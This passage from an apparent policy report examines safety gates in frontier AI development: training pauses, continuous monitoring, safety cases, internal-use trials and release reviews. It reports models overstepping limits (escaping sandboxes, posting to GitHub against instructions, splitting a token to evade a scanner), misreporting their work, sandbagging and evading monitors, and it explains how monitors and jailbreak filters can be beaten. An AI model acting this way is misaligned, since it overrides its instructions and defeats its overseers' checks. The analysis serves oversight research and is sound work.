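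| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | RL training of the latest models intended for deployment | Staff strengthened and attacked the research systems, and extended monitoring |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned frontier RL run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| 20 September to 1 October | RL training and internal use of frontier models | Staff fixed newly discovered weaknesses and improved monitoring and shutdown |

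OpenAI paused training in August because of the July incident and because it concluded on 7 August that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. According to Fortune, OpenAI had never before paused any part of development over safety.

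OpenAI paused only those internal uses of Astra that did not yet meet its stronger security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that smaller training runs and tests continued while the largest run was on hold, so that staff could study the models' behaviour and check the safeguards. This is a reasonable way to prepare for a large run, since in a small run the model has less time to learn unwanted behaviour and staff have less to supervise. However, small runs provide weak evidence about behaviour that appears only after long training.

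OpenAI also developed a test based on the July incident. It placed the hardest tasks from the same evaluation in a simulated environment, with security infrastructure as bait that a model might attack instead of doing the task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July, took the bait in 56% of tests when it ran without production safeguards, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but the test reproduces a known failure, and OpenAI had made a particular effort to train Astra to respect restrictions. A model could pass the test and still misbehave in ways nobody had thought to simulate.

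A developer also cannot assume that the next model will do as well. GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI decided not to release, was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to continue without permission, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further RL. A developer should therefore repeat its alignment tests for each RL run, even if it has already approved another model trained from the same base.

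The largest run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had formally rated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Its framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had stopped some of the work when it suspected Astra was Critical, then confirmed the rating once it was satisfied with the safeguards. Acting on a suspicion was more cautious than waiting for a formal rating. But OpenAI was still working out its new requirements while the run was on hold, so an outsider could not tell whether it had met a fixed standard or chosen one it could meet.

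The September pause followed the escape of an agent in training, described in the first section, and lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws before it resumed training. It reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a very capable agent could find one with more effort.

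Some outside evidence on that point comes from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, which had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. When training restarted, much as in August, outsiders knew that OpenAI had done a lot of work but had to rely on its own claim that the work was enough.

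### Monitoring between tests

Because an agent can do damage within hours, a developer also needs to monitor the run continuously. In the system OpenAI described in August, small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. If a classifier flags something suspicious, more powerful automated investigators examine the agent's reasoning, its tool use and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

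OpenAI requires this monitoring for all RL training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, the requirement covers any use with tools. The requirement therefore depends on the model's capabilities and what it can access, not on how much compute was used to train it. The rule would have covered the July evaluation.

The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the inference being monitored, which is the work of running the model. If a job needs 1,000 processors to run its agents, the monitors need about 200 more. That is enough for a research team to want an exemption, which is a good reason to make coverage a condition of starting the job.

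OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that it was a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. Like a safety gate, this rule puts the burden of proof on those who want the work to continue. But it depends on people following it, because the system OpenAI described in August did not stop the job automatically.

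False alarms make such a rule difficult to keep. In the earlier example, a run had 50 million tasks and 50 real attempts to get past restrictions. A monitor that caught 95% of these attempts and wrongly flagged one harmless task in 100,000 would produce about 48 true alerts and 500 false ones. (These figures are invented.) About nine in ten alerts would be false, and after a few weeks staff might be slow to stop an expensive run for the next one. The developer could make the monitor less sensitive, at the risk of missing a real escape, or pay for further automated checks, like OpenAI's later stages, to filter out the false alarms.

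In September, the escaping agent was detected well within OpenAI's target, but staff took two and a half hours to stop its job. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, they missed the deadline by a wide margin. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) partly blames a failed kill switch. Before a run begins, staff should rehearse stopping it and time the rehearsal from the first alert until the last agent has stopped.

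### Safety cases for RL training

On 28 September, while its own training was still paused, OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier RL runs. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and engineers already use them in aviation and nuclear power. The proposal would put a safety gate within the research stage, where the July and September incidents happened.

The Indian Express groups the technical guidelines under three headings: alignment training, containment and monitoring.

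Alignment training is meant to stop the model from learning to misbehave. Developers would use AI agents and people to check the training data, and would correct the scoring so that cheating did not earn a reward. They would also hide the model's written reasoning from the automated graders that score its work. If graders could mark down a model for writing that it planned to cheat, it might learn to cheat without writing about it, and the monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

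OpenAI also wants developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set a level at which this blocks further progress. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks when it believes they are real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 30% of tests, staff will measure a rate of 0.7%, but if it recognises 90%, they will measure 0.1% and underestimate the problem tenfold. Above some level of recognition, staff can learn very little from a good test result about how the model will behave elsewhere, and the safety case needs other evidence.

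To test containment, developers would have checkpoints from the training run try to break out of the sandboxes and the systems around them. A sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain this one, so developers have to repeat the test as training progresses. The test is also risky, as events in July showed, and OpenAI would require a safety analysis before each one. Developers would also have to test every service the model could reach during training.

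Developers would watch runs live and accept some false alarms so that they miss few real incidents. They would log the agents' activity in records that nobody, including the agents, could alter. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This is stronger than the August rule, but it might not have helped in September, when somebody responded within minutes and the delay came later. A more useful rule would pause the run automatically unless staff had ruled out the danger by the deadline.

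The proposal would also have several senior managers review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. IT之家 also mentions a requirement that developers be able to trace everything a misaligned model has been used for. If a model that cheats has been grading another model's work, it may have rewarded cheating there too, and stopping the first model's run would not repair the second model.

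The guidelines cover RL training but not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express. Read strictly, they might not cover a separate evaluation like the one in July, although OpenAI's August monitoring rule would. Safety cases for RL also don't address the theft of a checkpoint during pretraining, so security needs its own check before the pretraining run starts.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. Mowshowitz thought the plan would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI carried it out in full, but did not know whether it would be enough. In November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

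A safety case can also go out of date during the run. If the developer approves a run in which agents have no internet access and later adds a service that can reach the internet, the argument for containment no longer holds. The safety case also goes out of date if misbehaviour rises above the agreed limit, or if a new checkpoint breaks out of a sandbox that contained the previous one. Any of these events should trigger another review of the run, even if its effective compute has not doubled.

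## What should be settled before a developer uses its own new model?

A developer's own staff are usually the first people to use a new model after a training run ends. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI used and tested GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Outsiders usually learn very little about how a company uses a model during this period, or what it checked beforehand.

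### Why internal use is a stage of its own

During training, a model works on tasks that engineers have built for it. Once staff start using it, it may work on the company's source code, use an employee's credentials, or contribute to research that shapes the next model. If the model makes a bad change to a customer's script, the customer's software breaks. Inside the company, the script might be the one that scores safety tests, and changing one line could let a dangerous model pass. Delaney and colleagues add that such damage could compound, because a model may also write training data or grade work for its successor.

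Dishonest employees are a separate danger. They could misuse the model or steal its weights, and some employees use helpful-only versions. A model that is never released may also never get the outside testing that comes with a launch.

Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) instead counts any model that does privileged work such as AI research or maintaining the training systems, even if customers can use it too.

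The choice of definition affects when a safety gate applies. If a company lets a model that is already on sale change its training code without approval, a review is needed only under the second definition. The second definition is the better trigger because much of the added danger comes from what the model can access.

### The argument for a gate before internal use

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised safety policies for concentrating on tests before release. That approach suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. Tests just before release come too late to prevent theft, misuse by an employee or harm from the model's own actions. METR pointed out that laboratories studying dangerous pathogens must meet strict security requirements long before they have a product.

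METR wanted developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also asked for better forecasts, stronger security and monitoring, published rules for decisions about internal use, and protection for whistleblowers. Security has to come first because stopping internal use ends the risk from that use but does not prevent theft of the weights.

Stix and colleagues concentrate on two more distant threats. One is a scheming model, which secretly pursues its own goals. If staff unknowingly used it for AI research, or in place of safety researchers, it could gain resources and influence unnoticed. The other is a company whose models speed up its research so much that it gains enormous power out of public view, and democratic institutions can no longer keep it in check.

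To address the first threat, they recommend testing for scheming before internal use, and testing whether the company could control the model if it did scheme. A scheming model might behave well in the first test. The second doesn't depend on the model revealing its real intentions, because staff can instruct it to sabotage some work and count how often the monitors catch it.

Testing the model does much less to address the second threat, since a perfectly obedient model could make a power grab easier. The more useful recommendations for that threat are tiers of access, a board to oversee internal deployment, and confidential reports to government before deployment begins. Stix and colleagues also want companies and governments to plan together for emergencies in which these measures fail.

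By late 2026, the two leading American developers broadly accepted the need for some check at this stage. OpenAI's November scheme requires a safety review before internal deployment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wants companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they use a new frontier model internally. The harder problem is that some faults may not appear until staff use the model.

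### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model that could work by itself for very long periods. About two months before publication, the company had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of the model inside the company, and it began to misbehave in ways that the tests before deployment had missed.

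Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one internal evaluation, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, but under the contest's rules, entrants submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, got out and posted its method on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

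In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to get those solutions from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them only when the program ran. It told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner.

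A monitor that checks one action at a time might classify each of those steps as harmless. OpenAI paused internal access and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. If the monitor detects signs that the model is getting round a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the work continue. This gives a lot of responsibility to the person who wants the task finished, so a serious alert should also go to someone who doesn't depend on the result.

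OpenAI also turned the failures into new tests and made long sessions easier for users to inspect. It had found that its models tended to lose track of instructions during long tasks. When it trained the model to retain them, the model stayed within its limits for longer.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on one machine. The command timed out before it could run, so the lack of damage was partly luck.

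OpenAI then restored limited access, though it published no pass mark for the replay. In the several weeks between then and 20 July, it saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. That day, it traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, which had been working without such monitoring.

### Limited use as a form of testing

The model took an hour to escape its sandbox while trying to reach GitHub. A 30-minute test would have recorded at most some failed attempts, no matter how many times staff repeated it. So before using a new model internally, a developer should run at least some tests for as long as the tasks staff are likely to give it.

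Longer tests would still miss some failures, because nobody can reproduce every situation that staff will create. OpenAI argues that developers should therefore combine tests with limited, monitored use that they can pause or reverse. On this view, the first weeks of internal use are part of the assessment. The argument is sound if access really is limited and the developer widens it slowly.

Suppose 20 employees each use a model for five hours a day over ten working days, and nothing serious goes wrong in those 1,000 hours. As a rule of thumb, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about three serious failures per 1,000 hours. At that upper limit, 2,000 employees would see about 30 serious failures a day. If the company expanded to 200 employees first, they would see at most about three a day. Ten days without a serious failure in that group would add 10,000 hours of evidence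 and lower the upper limit for all 2,000 employees to about three a day. This assumes that new users set similar tasks, so a team with unusual work or wider permissions needs its own trial.

Limiting the number of users isn't enough, because some actions are irreversible. OpenAI quickly closed the model's GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating at the time. The submission leaked a clever training method, so it did little harm. If the model had posted a working password or part of its own weights, closing the submission would not have undone the leak either, and the consequences would have been much worse.

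The size of a trial depends on what the model can reach as well as how many people use it. A trial with 20 employees is not small if one of them gives the model access to the servers that store its weights. A developer could begin by giving the model a copy of some code, without live credentials or internet access, and having a person approve each change before it takes effect.

That suggests two gates within this stage, one before limited use and another before full use.

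| What to settle | Before limited use | Before full use |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Test them on tasks as long as those staff will set | Test again with the tools that staff now want to give the model |
| Behaviour | Check for every failure seen in earlier models | Investigate the alerts from limited use and test for any new failures |
| Access | Keep the model away from anything that staff could not restore or replace | Justify each new permission separately |
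| Monitoring | Have people or models attempt sabotage, and count how many attempts the monitors miss | Show that staff can still handle the alerts with many more users |

Anthropic appears to have treated limited and full use separately in at least one case. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company has delayed the "full internal deployment" of a frontier model. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei wrote that holding back internal and external launches had caused "costly delays".

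### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei aims to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human involvement. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes him arguing that even a short delay gives researchers more time to study a new model and stops it from immediately improving the next one. Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and Amodei wants a law to require 60 to 90 days.

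Some evidence suggests that models are already speeding up research at Anthropic. Tech Trenches reports that METR worked inside the company from August to October 2026 and found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR's estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Most of that gain came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone.

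At that sort of pace, a 14-day wait makes only a small difference. Suppose the next model needs 90 days of research with the old model, and the new one would let staff work 1.5 times as fast. If they use the new model immediately, they finish in 60 days. If they use the old one for the first 14 days, they finish in about 65. A 60-day wait would bring the total to 80 days.

The same rule would matter much more if a new model made research ten times as fast. The 90 days of work would then take nine days without a wait and about 22 with a 14-day wait. The rule therefore does little to slow today's research but would do more to slow a very rapid cycle, which is the danger Amodei has in mind. Reece also thinks it could limit the recursive part of the process.

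Two weeks is long enough to find failures like those in OpenAI's model. Anthropic could run 100 copies for ten days and collect 24,000 hours of behaviour, including tasks that take several days. Staff and outside evaluators would have time to read some of the records, repeat suspicious episodes and repair a monitor.

Extra copies don't help with damage that takes longer than two weeks to appear. If a model introduces a subtle fault into training data, nobody may notice until the successor has learned from it. A model that recognises tests may behave well throughout the wait. Staff also cannot watch how it behaves in capability research, because the rule forbids that work during the wait. When the wait ends, the model should therefore start this work on a small scale, with people checking its changes.

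Safety and security research can go ahead during the 14 days if Anthropic has found the model safe for internal use, according to マイナビニュース. This exemption makes sense because the newest model may be the best one available for finding security flaws. But an untrustworthy model could do more damage in safety research than in most other work. The real gate is therefore the decision that the model is safe enough for this research, since the 14 days end regardless of what has been learned.

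The exemption is also hard to define. OpenAI made its long-running model safer partly by training it to remember instructions, and that training would probably also make it better at long tasks. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research, and has not promised to publish a log of what the new model does during the wait. Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge these cases. Letting the evaluators already working inside the company inspect such a log would answer much of the objection.

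Read literally, the rule takes effect only when training ends, so it would not prevent a nearly finished checkpoint from helping with the next model. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that Mythos was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Anthropic could close this gap by applying the rule to checkpoints as soon as they surpass the company's previous best model.

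### What developers publish about internal use

Of the three companies compared here, Anthropic publishes the most detailed assessments. It issued a general risk report in February 2026 and a separate report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Charnock and colleagues describe how METR examined the sabotage assessment using existing internal documents and Anthropic's answers to its questions. A METR researcher, David Rein, also spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. He found several new vulnerabilities, which shows why a developer's description of its own monitoring isn't enough.

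OpenAI has published an account of its long-running model and disclosed that researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training of new Codex models. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that can withstand malicious insiders and misaligned models. Google DeepMind's framework gives examples of safeguards for internal deployments in which a model might undermine human control. Frameworks like these set out what a company intends to do, but outsiders also need evidence that it did so for a particular model.

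Charnock and colleagues found no standard procedure for such reports as of April 2026. They propose reporting simple facts that would make companies easier to compare, such as how long models work without human direction and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Outsiders would learn more from seeing that proportion fall from 90% to 20% than from a general promise of human oversight.

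Delaney and colleagues organise their proposed report around the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm.

| Source of danger | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Its skill at AI research, and its ability to reason without revealing its plans | Whether it takes the bait in staged tests, and how it has misbehaved in real work | Its permissions, and how well people and monitors supervise it |
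| An employee | How much more dangerous help the model gives than public models do | Vetting of staff, and records of security violations | Who has access, and whether the company logs and reviews their use |

A model can cause harm only if it has the capability, the inclination and the opportunity, so a developer can make up for doubts about one by reducing another. If tests cannot show whether a very capable model would sabotage research, the developer can still let it suggest changes that people check line by line. The developer would need much better evidence about the model's behaviour before letting it change the training code on its own.

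Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed description of the monitoring could help an employee or a model avoid it. Delaney and colleagues propose sending the section on insiders to regulators in confidence. But secrecy also makes it easier to leave out awkward findings. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". According to Tech Trenches, when METR reported on its months inside the company, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

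Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, finds the reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, and occasionally Google, revealing and sometimes embarrassing to the companies. But he doubts that anyone could design a required report that would be hard for an unwilling company to game. More specific questions would at least make evasion easier to spot. A company can call its oversight "robust" whatever the facts, but an evaluator can check a claim that experts review 90% of changes to its training code.

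Delaney and colleagues want a new report, with an argument that the model is safe to deploy, whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. If a company reported only once a quarter, staff could start using a model the day after one report and continue for nearly three months before the next. Mythos Preview went from first internal use to public announcement in half that time.

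## What should be settled before release, and what should reopen the question afterwards?

A release decision has to cover the model version, who can use it, and its tools and filters together, because the same weights can be acceptable inside a monitored service and too dangerous as a free download. The decision can also go out of date, since companies keep changing their products after launch.

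### How to reach a decision

Before testing, the developer should write down what it plans to release: the version of the weights, the tools, the filters, the customers and the most computation anyone can spend on one task. Otherwise people can easily apply a test result to the wrong configuration. OpenAI had several configurations of GPT-6 Astra, including the ordinary product, one with fewer restrictions for approved security workers, and a helpful-only version for testing. It measured some of Astra's published scores for writing exploits on the configuration for security workers. A reader who took those scores to describe the ordinary product would overestimate what most customers could do with it.

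The developer then measures the model's ability with its safeguards off. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI uses the most powerful settings, a variant that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolding, which is software that helps a model plan and use tools. If the company intends to publish the weights, testers may also fine-tune the model for the dangerous task, because attackers will be able to do the same.

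Refusals can hide a lot of ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that Astra scored 48% on a test of correcting mistakes in laboratory procedures, and 63% after adjusting for the questions it refused. Both figures were above OpenAI's warning level of 36%. If the warning level had been 55%, a tester who counted refusals as failures would have concluded that Astra was below it.

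A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Astra could do this undetected when OpenAI told it to. If testers cannot overcome this problem, OpenAI's framework allows them to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

The next step is to test the safeguards by attacking them. Many attackers use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each jailbreak independently has an 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tries ten has a 59% chance of getting at least one through.

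Suppose a separate filter catches 95% of the dangerous answers that the model fails to refuse. Each attempt then has about a 0.4% chance of success. Ten attempts succeed about 4% of the time, but 100 attempts succeed about 35% of the time, so the developer also needs to find and ban people who keep trying. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the refusals and the filter fail independently, when a prompt that gets past one may well get past the other.

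Staff can now return to the threat models and ask what could still go wrong. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises to leave a margin for error when it judges the remaining risk, for example by treating a model as having crossed a capability threshold when tests cannot rule this out. The framework covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so it includes much smaller disasters than the *Preparedness Framework* does. OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. Staff can check later changes against this record.

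If the risk is too high for the planned release, a narrower one may still be acceptable.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can do if something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trial with selected testers | A few known organisations | Talk to each tester, and end the trial within hours |
| Special access for approved customers | People who have passed checks | Remove one customer or tighten the checks |
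| General service with some functions restricted | Almost anyone, for most kinds of work | Change the filters, ban accounts or withdraw the model |
| Published weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Warn people, and offer a safer version that they may ignore |

### How three developers decide

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all test models' capabilities and safeguards before release, but they organise the decision differently. OpenAI ties it to each deployment, using a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels and uses tests meant to give early warning that a model is approaching one. If a model reaches a level, an internal governance body must approve a safety case before general release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in 2026, relies on periodic risk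 reports that assess the company's models together.

Anthropic's approach makes it easier to see the total risk from everything the company runs, but the company can release a new model between reports, so it needs a separate assessment at launch. OpenAI's approach ties the evidence to each product, but someone has to notice when several individually acceptable products add up to an unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind asks for a structured argument, which is easier to criticise than a set of scores, but it does so only once a model has reached a critical level.

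All three have to deal with inconclusive tests. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that tests can show an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. Zhang also reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 even though it could not confidently rule out that the model would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had concerns about Mythos's hacking ability and limited access to selected organisations. OpenAI's practice of assuming the worse answer is sensible in such cases, as long as it leads to stronger safeguards and not just a different label.

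### Why the form of release matters

A limited release lets a developer correct its mistakes. If 200 approved companies use a model and one of them finds a jailbreak, the developer can block that jailbreak for all 200. It can also give more people access once it has seen how the first group uses the model.

Limited access can also give defenders a head start. Suppose a new model can find 600 serious flaws in widely used software, and maintainers can repair 75 a month. If only approved defenders have the model for the first six months, maintainers can repair 450 flaws before criminals get similar help. If everyone gets the model on the first day, criminals can search for all 600. The head start is limited because models with published weights are only six months to a year behind the best closed ones, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that Zhang cites. Some organisations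 will also be slow to install the repairs.

Publishing a model's weights lets researchers study it without the developer's permission, lets people adapt it to their own needs, and reduces a few companies' control over a powerful technology. Supporters also argue that if more people can examine software, they will find and fix more flaws. Zhang doubts that this still favours defenders, because an attacker needs only one flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them.

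OpenAI faced this choice in August 2025 with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. According to Zhang, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and its developers concluded that releasing it could add new biological risk. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. OpenAI published the weights. The comparison with rival models was a reasonable argument that releasing one more would add little risk, but the Frontier Model Forum warned that this kind of comparison can let risk rise gradually.

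### The release of GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI suspected that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity and then began testing the model's safeguards more intensively. On a standard test called ExploitBench, Astra got a perfect score for turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra could not exploit the given flaw, so it used a different one from 2024 that it had memorized.

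OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control. These results led to the Critical rating on 1 September. In biology, Astra stayed below the company's preliminary warning levels for Critical ability, including on three new tests that used unpublished laboratory data.

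OpenAI released the model two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes a compromise in which most customers would get Astra, but only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cybersecurity functions. OpenAI planned to extend these functions to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that seem risky. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

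The restrictions mainly address malicious customers. They do less to control the model's own conduct, because an ordinary customer's agent runs on a model with the same hacking skill, even if the model refuses requests to use that skill. To address that danger, OpenAI relies on alignment and on monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools. If a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, it may ask the user to review the next step, but the task stops if the customer's own software is calling the model.

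OpenAI had some good evidence on Astra's alignment. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, Astra never tried to get round an automated reviewer's decision to reject one of its actions. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to sabotage certain tasks, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. Astra might therefore have received fewer flags partly because its misbehaviour was harder to see.

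Transformer argued that Astra might be pretending to behave well to pass OpenAI's tests, because the model was remarkably aware of being evaluated. OpenAI had found no evidence that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and its worst monitoring results came from tests in which it had asked the model to evade detection. Both points are reasons to be cautious about the criticism, but neither makes the monitor reliable.

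The AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises before release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which had fewer tests. Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive software developers, and in some runs it continued after reading that anything not listed was off limits.

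The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra may have detected that the targets were not real. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's bait test, which Astra had passed. The most likely explanation is that Astra had learned to respect limits in situations like the Hugging Face incident, but that this behaviour carried over only partly to other situations. A more capable model may also finish more of the attacks it starts. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in its tests did not establish reliability across settings.

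Overall, OpenAI's case that it could keep criminals from misusing Astra was stronger than its case that Astra would always stay within its instructions. OpenAI made both cases itself and published the full system card on launch day, so most outsiders could not examine the evidence until customers were getting the model.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and Codex in October, but it announced on 28 September that it would not release the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays two reasons from the *Wall Street Journal*. In some tests the model did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

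GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model completed complex tasks more successfully and was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before the work is done. Jain said it was difficult to make an agent persistent without making it overstep its limits.

Suppose an agent has to update a spreadsheet and finds that its login has expired. A lazy agent gives up. A careful agent asks the user for a new login. An overeager agent finds a colleague's login, finishes the job and does not mention how. If a test only counts finished spreadsheets, the overeager agent alone gets full marks, and a developer relying on that test would release it instead of the careful one.

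The example also shows why a capability threshold was not enough. GPT-6 Astra had already reached the highest cyber level in OpenAI's framework and passed its release review. A review that looked only at dangerous abilities and defences against criminals might have allowed GPT-6.1 Astra's release under the same conditions. A comparison of how the two models behaved stopped the release.

According to thezvi, Sam Altman described the decision to hold the model back as part of the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of how firm OpenAI's gate is. Few customers want an agent that lies about its work, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to hold the model back, and it was already selling a predecessor less than a month old. A model that customers loved and that was dangerous mainly to other people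 would be a harder test.

Jain did not say what score the model should have reached, so outsiders cannot tell how far it fell short. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI would look for the root cause of the deception and use RL to reward the correct behaviour. If faulty RL caused the deception, OpenAI can reuse the base model as it hopes to, but if the problem began in pretraining, later models could inherit it.

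### Changes that reopen the question

Each release decision depends on assumptions about the model, its safeguards and its users. OpenAI's framework requires a new review if a significant change in deployment means the old reports no longer reasonably apply. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, publishing the weights and adding major features. The framework also has a rule for updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in ability, but this rule works only if the company tests small updates too.

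Suppose a developer has released a programming assistant to 500 approved companies. The assistant can suggest code but cannot run it, it can use at most an hour of computation per task, and its filter blocks nine in ten dangerous requests. Each of the following changes would invalidate a different assumption.

| Change | Assumption it breaks | Review it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Another month of RL on programming tasks | The model on sale has the skills and habits that staff tested | Repeat the tests of ability, behaviour and safeguards on the new version |
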